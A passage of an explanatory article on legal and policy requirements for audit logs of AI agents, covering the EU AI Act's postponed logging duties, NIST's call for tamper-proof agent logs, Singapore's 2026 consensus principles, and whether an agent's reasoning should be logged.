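Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 requires providers to keep those logs. Neither duty applies yet. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and the later one to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

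Many agents will never be subject to these duties. Surapani and colleagues note that even in a sensitive area, a system may be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares work for a person, unless it profiles people. An agent that orders toner is very unlikely to count as high-risk. The Act requires traceability but doesn't specify how to achieve it, so a hash chain is optional, though it may help a provider show compliance.

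Older audit rules, such as those for US health records and payment cards, assume that each transaction takes place in one application. Surapani and colleagues argue that these rules fit agents badly because a single agent action may leave records with several companies.

In the United States, NIST's concept paper on agent identity and authorization identifies gaps in audit trail integrity and non-repudiation. Non-repudiation means that a party can't credibly deny having authorised or taken an action. According to Surapani and colleagues, the paper calls for logs that agents can't tamper with.

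The international consensus on AI safety that Singapore convened in May 2026 is more specific about who should do what, though its advice is not legally binding. It includes auditability among ten principles for managing agents, along with least privilege and traceable identity. It recommends that developers build logging into their agents and that the organisations deploying them protect the logs from tampering. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating system should keep the agents' records consistent, including across organisations.

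The Singapore text also recommends logging an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. That could help explain why Ana's agent split the toner order. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their records because its form varies between models, it can expose private information, and some model providers may forbid customers to log it.
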